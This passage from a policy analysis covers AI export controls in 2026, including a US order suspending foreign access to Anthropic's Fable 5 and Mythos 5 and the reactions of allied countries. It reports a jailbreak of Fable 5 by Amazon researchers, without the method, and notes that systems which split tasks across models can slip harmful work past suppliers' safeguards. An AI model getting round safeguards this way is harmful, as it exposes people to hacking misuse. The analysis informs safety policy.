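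Since the listing, Z.ai has still not published a framework. The institute's review of its GLM-5 technical report found a cyber benchmark score, presented as a measure of capability, but no assessment of catastrophic risk. CAISI notes that Z.ai reported no safeguard results for GLM-5.2. Technical reports vary in what they cover, so two or three of them are too few to show whether these omissions reflect declining openness.

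Zhipu's missing framework would be better evidence against the Entity List if other signatories had kept their promise. Mistral signed the same commitments on the same day and has never been on the list, but it also had no framework by June 2026. Zhipu also had eight of the nine months allowed for writing one before the United States sanctioned it, and the listing does not forbid the company to publish documents.

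The Future of Life Institute's grades show no clear decline either. In its 2024 index, Zhipu received D+ or lower and Meta was the company that failed, according to *“Future of Life Institute” AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published six months after the listing, gave Zhipu an F, with a score of 0.62. Zhipu's grade rose to a D that winter and was a D−, with a score of 0.88, in July 2026. Over the year to July 2026, xAI's score fell from 1.23 to 0.65 without any American sanctions. The institute changed its indicators and reviewers between editions, so small changes in score mean little.

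Z.ai also kept some contact with Western safety organisations. It answered the institute's 2026 survey, which Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Reviewers considered it more transparent than its Chinese peers but criticised it for leaving the problem of highly advanced AI entirely to government guidance. The listing may have discouraged American testers from working with Z.ai or made its managers less interested in foreign commitments, but any such effect was too small or too private to appear in this record.

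Exclusion may have had a larger effect by encouraging Chinese companies to be more open. Jin and colleagues found that Z.ai and Moonshot AI both became more open as American chip controls tightened. If the controls contributed to that choice, they indirectly weakened safeguards. But Mistral and Meta, which were not excluded, also chose openness, Meta with Llama, so the Chinese companies could have done the same for commercial reasons even without the controls.

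Publishing weights also lets outsiders inspect a model without the developer's cooperation. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers, although Z.ai was on the Entity List and had commissioned no outside testing. CAISI published its findings three weeks after the release, and by then people had downloaded copies that Z.ai could not recall.

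## The June 2026 order against foreign use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the United States ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day. US chip controls had mainly targeted China, but this order also shut out allies who had expected to remain customers. Their reactions are the most direct recent evidence on whether losing access leads countries to build their own models, though six months is a short time to produce a frontier model.

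### Eighteen days without Fable 5

In April Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. By June the model had found 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity, according to InfoQ (2026). On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards good enough for a public release, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out.

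Researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Officials heard about it through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). On the afternoon of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, News Times (2026) reported.

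Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and objected that recalling a product over one narrow bypass would halt new releases across the industry if applied as a general standard.

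Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in later tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws the bypass had revealed. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code exploiting one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. If so, the order denied foreigners very little that they could not already get from a Chinese company. But Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to play down the problem, and officials may have known more than they told the company. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* mentions a possible worry that a group linked to China would reach Mythos through the bypass, but the report relies on anonymous sources.

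On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Four days later he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick wrote on X that the two sides had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

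The order led Anthropic, the leading company, to strengthen some of its safety practices. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, and to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. It had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, so only part of this was new.

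The episode could also make companies more reluctant to report flaws, since one report from Amazon led to a competitor's product being withdrawn, including from Amazon's own cloud customers. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It would score how much new capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. A government could use the scale to reserve shutdowns for the most serious jailbreaks.

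### Whether this was the first export control on a model

The order was the first export control to target specific AI models, according to Chow (2026) in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*. Graylin and Rosenwasser claim slightly more broadly that the United States had never before applied export controls to a model rather than to chips. That seems to conflict with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, whose licence requirement for some unpublished model weights applied worldwide (Covington, 2025).

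According to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that rule took effect on 13 January 2025. The Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and then started to rescind it, but had not finished by May 2026. The control on weights was therefore still in the Code of Federal Regulations a month before the order to Anthropic. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says, less exactly, that the Trump administration rescinded the rule.

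The June order was therefore the first control on a model that Washington enforced, and the first to name particular models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the Diffusion Rule controlled weights, while the order treated use through an API as an export. The older rule was also much less strict toward allies. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe an exception that let companies from the United States and certain partner countries send closed weights to most of the world. A French bank could have kept using an American model under the Diffusion Rule without holding a copy, but the June order barred it from using the model.

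The Commerce Department may not have had the power to issue this order. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it advised companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export if they received no technology or source code. A user of Fable 5 sees only its answers. The department could reply that a rival can distil a model from its answers, so giving access amounts to handing over the technology. But the Harvard essay notes that, under the same regulations, showing a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Anthropic also had a narrower defence against distillation, since Fable 5 slowed down when someone seemed to be using it to train a student model, according to the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?*.

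An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued the government on 23 June. Lifting the order a week later did not settle whether the department could issue another. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department clear authority over remote access. If it passed, foreign customers would have more reason to expect a second cut-off.

### The first reactions

Graylin and Rosenwasser name three products that appeared within days of the order and say the timing was no coincidence. That may be true of the announcements, but developers cannot train a large model in a day, and all three products depended on earlier work. The table sorts these products and the main later reactions by the five responses open to an excluded actor.

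| Reaction | Date in 2026 | Response | What existed before the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | 13 June | Offered a supplier to switch to, or weights to adapt | The finished model |
| Rio de Janeiro's city model | 14 June | Adapting open weights | Alibaba's Qwen |
| French assistant for civil servants | 16 June | Switching to a domestic supplier | A trial with 10,000 staff |
| Sakana's Fugu | 22 June | Switching among suppliers | Two research papers and a trial version |
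| Proposed Indian AI fund | June | Could pay for building | A national AI programme |
| Mistral's Large 4 | October | Training from scratch | Earlier models in the same series |

GLM-5.2 gave foreign customers an alternative, and Z.ai advertised it as a model that anyone could download and run regardless of borders. The order probably helped Z.ai's marketing and may have affected the release date. But Z.ai had been training models under heavier American restrictions since January 2025, when it was added to the Entity List.

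Fugu is easier to mistake for independent development. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, says in *Sakana Fugu* that its Fugu Ultra version matches Fable 5 and Mythos Preview on demanding tests "without the risk of export controls". Fugu is itself a language model, but Sakana trained it mainly to break up hard tasks, send the parts to other models and combine their answers. If it loses one supplier, it can send the work to another.

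Sakana said it would later add open models and more of its own to the pool, so the first version presumably relied heavily on other companies' closed models. Many of the best closed models are American, and an order covering all of them would leave Fugu with far fewer good models to use. The claim about export controls is therefore too strong. The order gave Sakana a selling point, but close to 500 people had tried the product before its launch.

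Most of Anthropic's customers waited or used something else. Fable 5 had been available for three days, too short for many businesses to depend on it, and customers could go back to Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Evasion, which is common among Chinese users of Claude, was impossible because false accounts could not reach a model that Anthropic had switched off. The shutdown is therefore weak evidence of how customers would react to a long ban that left the models running for Americans.

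Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were close substitutes for most purposes, so foreign users lost little. The order may have had more effect on what governments expect in future. The French council treated it as another step towards making such cut-offs normal, and a government that agrees has to plan for the possibility of a longer ban on more models.

### New money and old plans

On 16 June the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced €655 million for AI. "France must have its own tools," he said (Landauro, 2026, *France to invest €655 million in AI*). He also warned against relying on partners who could cut off access (Modern Ghana, 2026, *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools*).

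The money came four days after the order, and The Next Web's *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot* describes it as a top-up to France 2030, an existing investment programme. Officials could hardly have planned and costed the spending in four days, so the order probably changed the speech more than the budget. The French government's *France 2030* (2026) shows that the 28 AI projects ministers presented two days later were chosen through a call for proposals that opened in September 2025, so the order probably affected their presentation more than their selection. France has had a national AI strategy since 2018.

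The order may have had more influence on some French decisions. France's domestic intelligence agency said it would end its contract with the American data company Palantir, and Modern Ghana reports that this followed the loss of Fable 5. The government also extended an assistant based on Mistral's models from 10,000 civil servants to a million, for about €700,000. That is a cheap way to reduce dependence, at 70 cents per person, but the government is buying a model that already exists.

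Mistral was reportedly in talks to raise around €3 billion at a valuation of €20 billion, nearly double its value nine months earlier. Its new marketing chief thanked Anthropic and the American government for making the company's position so interesting, according to The Next Web. Investors may well have valued Mistral more highly after the order, though its value could have risen for other reasons over those nine months.

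In late October Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model and the most substantial from an allied country since the order. Mistral could have done some of the training after 12 June. But it had been training its own models since 2023 and had already released several in the Large series. It would almost certainly have built another even with full access to Fable 5, so the difference that exclusion made (*p₁ − p₀*) was close to zero. If the order brought Mistral more money, the effect should appear in later and larger models.

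India had stronger reasons to be alarmed, since it is Anthropic's second-largest market. The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (2026) reports proposals for a fund of ₹500 billion (about $5 billion) a year, along with calls to use open-source and Chinese models. By comparison, the government's existing AI programme, approved in 2024, has about ₹104 billion for five years. But the fund was proposed within two days of the shutdown, which makes the proposal weak evidence that anyone will pay for it.

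Other national programmes predate the order. Japanese newspapers reported in December 2025 that the government planned about ¥1 trillion in support for a domestic model over five years. South Korea chose five teams to build national models in August 2025, and A.X K1 came out of that programme. The European Commission presented a package on technological sovereignty only days before the order. Szczepanski (2026), in *Fable 5*, remarked that Europe had plenty of strategies and plans but lacked results.

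These governments were already worried about depending on American technology, and the order seemed to prove them right. It may have protected their programmes from budget cuts or made voters more willing to pay for them. Either would affect independent development, but the effect would show up in spending over several years. A comparison of budgets before and after June 2026 would also have to allow for AI's rapid progress, which gives every government a reason to spend more.

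### What a middle power can afford

Graylin and Rosenwasser put the largest technology companies' 2026 spending on AI infrastructure at roughly $725 billion. France's €655 million is about a thousandth of that, and even the €3 billion that Mistral hoped to raise is about 0.5 per cent. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because much of the companies' equipment serves customers instead of training models. But a developer has to pay for new chips, experiments and staff every year to stay at the frontier. Kaufmann (2026), in *Europe races to close AI gap with the US*, also names funding and regulation as continuing obstacles.

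A useful model can cost far less than the best ones, as DeepSeek's V3 did. A middle power can therefore afford a model some way behind the best, which is enough for many purposes, such as helping a civil servant summarise a file.

Cyber defence is harder with an older model, because the defender has to find flaws before attackers who may have something better. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the shutdown had weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. Allies need a model near the frontier for this work, and few of them could build one. This strengthens the United States Studies Centre's case that Australia should bargain for access. It also explains why a government might pay for a national model for other uses and still want Mythos for cyber defence.

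### The safety practices of the companies that gained

Sakana's later product, Fugu-Cyber, is close to a direct test of the second link. Sakana built it for cyber defence and reports that it scored 86.9 per cent on a test of verifying real software flaws, similar to Mythos Preview. Sakana screens applicants for access, whereas a company offering such abilities to excluded customers might be expected to sell them to anyone if exclusion weakened safety norms. Applicants must explain their intended use and provide verified contact details, and staff review each application by hand. The usage policy prohibits offensive misuse and, according to Sakana's *Introducing Fugu-Cyber*, follows the industry's safety standards.

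Sakana thus copied the practice of restricting a dangerous model to vetted users, even though the same announcement complained about "fearmongering" over what such models can do. It did not say which industry standards it meant, and a careful application form does not guarantee that applications are reviewed carefully. The general version of Fugu, which anyone could buy, was also useful for security work. One early user said it had completed a full security assessment from a single instruction, without taking destructive actions or going beyond the task.

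Fugu relies on other companies' models, so those companies' safeguards still apply to the requests it sends. This limits how far Sakana's standards can fall below its suppliers'. But a system that divides up tasks could weaken the suppliers' safeguards, because each part of a harmful project may look harmless on its own. The suppliers would find this hard to detect unless they could see the original request.

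Mistral is subject to stronger formal rules than most American companies because it falls under the European Union's AI Act. Officials gained the power to enforce the Act's duties for the most powerful models on 2 August 2026, nearly three months before Large 4 came out. Those duties probably apply to a model of that size, and publishing the weights does not exempt it. A European customer who switched from Anthropic to Mistral would therefore still have had a supplier overseen by a safety regulator.

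Mistral nevertheless came last in the Future of Life Institute's July index. The order lasted less than three weeks, so it cannot explain that ranking. A developer inside the institutions can be careless even if it has never been shut out. Enforcement of the AI Act may still improve Mistral's record.

GLM-5.2 fits the claim better, since an excluded Chinese company released it and testers found its safeguards weaker than those of the leading American models. But Z.ai finished it before the order, so the order did not change the safeguards it had on 13 June. If the order reduced safety, it did so by moving customers to models with weaker safeguards. Someone who switched from Fable 5 to a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 gave up unusually strict safeguards for ones that users can remove. Rio de Janeiro's model has a similar weakness, because the city took on some of a developer's responsibilities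 when it adapted open weights, and further training can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it to.

This harm was probably small in June, because most customers had other closed models to use. A longer ban would have led more of them to switch and left American companies with less influence over how foreigners use AI, at a time when Anthropic was promising Washington more monitoring of misuse.

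### China considers its own restrictions

China had kept foreign chatbots out for years but had let its companies give their best models away. In July 2026 The News International reported that Chinese officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in the draft catalogue that exempts access through an API.

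The draft is almost the reverse of the American order, which stopped foreigners from using a model whose weights had never left Anthropic's control. The Chinese approach disrupts customers less and lets the supplier monitor what they do. It also leaves customers dependent on a supplier that can cut them off later.

Either government might have tightened control even if the other had not. China has used export controls on rare earths and other technologies for years, and its companies now have models worth protecting. Still, the timing is consistent with imitation. In June, the French council had observed that the American government's idea of digital sovereignty was coming to resemble China's, with the state asserting control over its companies' technology.

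If Beijing adopts the controls and applies them to weights, they could affect other countries more than the June order did. Rio de Janeiro, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates all built on Qwen. Versions they have already downloaded would keep working but would fall behind newer models. Governments would then have to rent models from one of two countries that had both shown they were willing to restrict them, rely on companies such as Mistral, or train their own.

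### Guaranteed access and joint development

On 17 June, five days after the order, French President Emmanuel Macron met G7 leaders and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI at Evian. They discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). Nine days later, the American government's list of partners included more than 100 American institutions and their foreign employees, while foreign governments and companies were still waiting for access. When the controls ended, Anthropic said it was working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to international partners as well.

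A promise from Anthropic would not be enough, because it wanted to keep serving its foreign customers on 12 June and the US government prevented it. Keeping a copy of the weights in an allied country might not help either, because the order also required a licence for transfers within a foreign country. A useful guarantee would have to bind the US government, for example through a treaty or a law that allowed cut-offs only for stated reasons and after notice. Anthropic has asked for a legal process of this kind, though mainly to protect its releases. Mayer Brown suggests a smaller step, which is for the Commerce Department to publish the technical features that make a model subject to control.

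Europeans have had reason to doubt informal promises since the United States changed its terms for launching their satellites. An AI guarantee would be more credible if the United States stood to lose something by breaking it, such as foreign customers or cooperation on chipmaking equipment, much of which comes from the Netherlands and Japan.

Washington would want conditions in return, as nuclear suppliers do. It could ask for secure data centres, incident reports and limits on who may use the model. Semafor reports that American officials objected to Anthropic giving Mythos to a partner they considered too close to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. So even a close ally's companies might not qualify. Conditions like these could spread safety practices to countries that would otherwise adopt none, which a complete ban cannot do. They would be harder to impose on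 customers who already had a good Chinese alternative.

Countries that doubt any guarantee could pool their money. About 20 European universities, companies and computing centres started OpenEuroLLM in February 2025 to build open models in European languages, but its €37.4 million budget is far too small to build frontier models. Advocates of a larger project often compare it to CERN, the European physics laboratory, or to Airbus. Ariane is at least as good a precedent, since it also depended on a bargain among governments with different priorities.

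Joint development could also reduce the number of separate developers. If five countries each build a model, most of their safety teams will be small, while one shared laboratory could afford a good team. But if the race models are right, a joint project that caught up might make the American companies less careful, unless it also reduced hostility between the two sides.

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed to avoid this by giving one multinational consortium the exclusive right to build the most advanced AI, with its members enforcing a moratorium on everyone else. The United States and China would both have to give up their leading companies' freedom to compete, and neither has shown any sign of accepting that. A project among middle powers would be easier to start, but its members would have to agree on who holds the model's weights. If only the host country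 had them, its government could quickly cut off the others. If every member had a copy, none could be cut off, but thieves would have more places to steal the model from, and any member could remove its safeguards.
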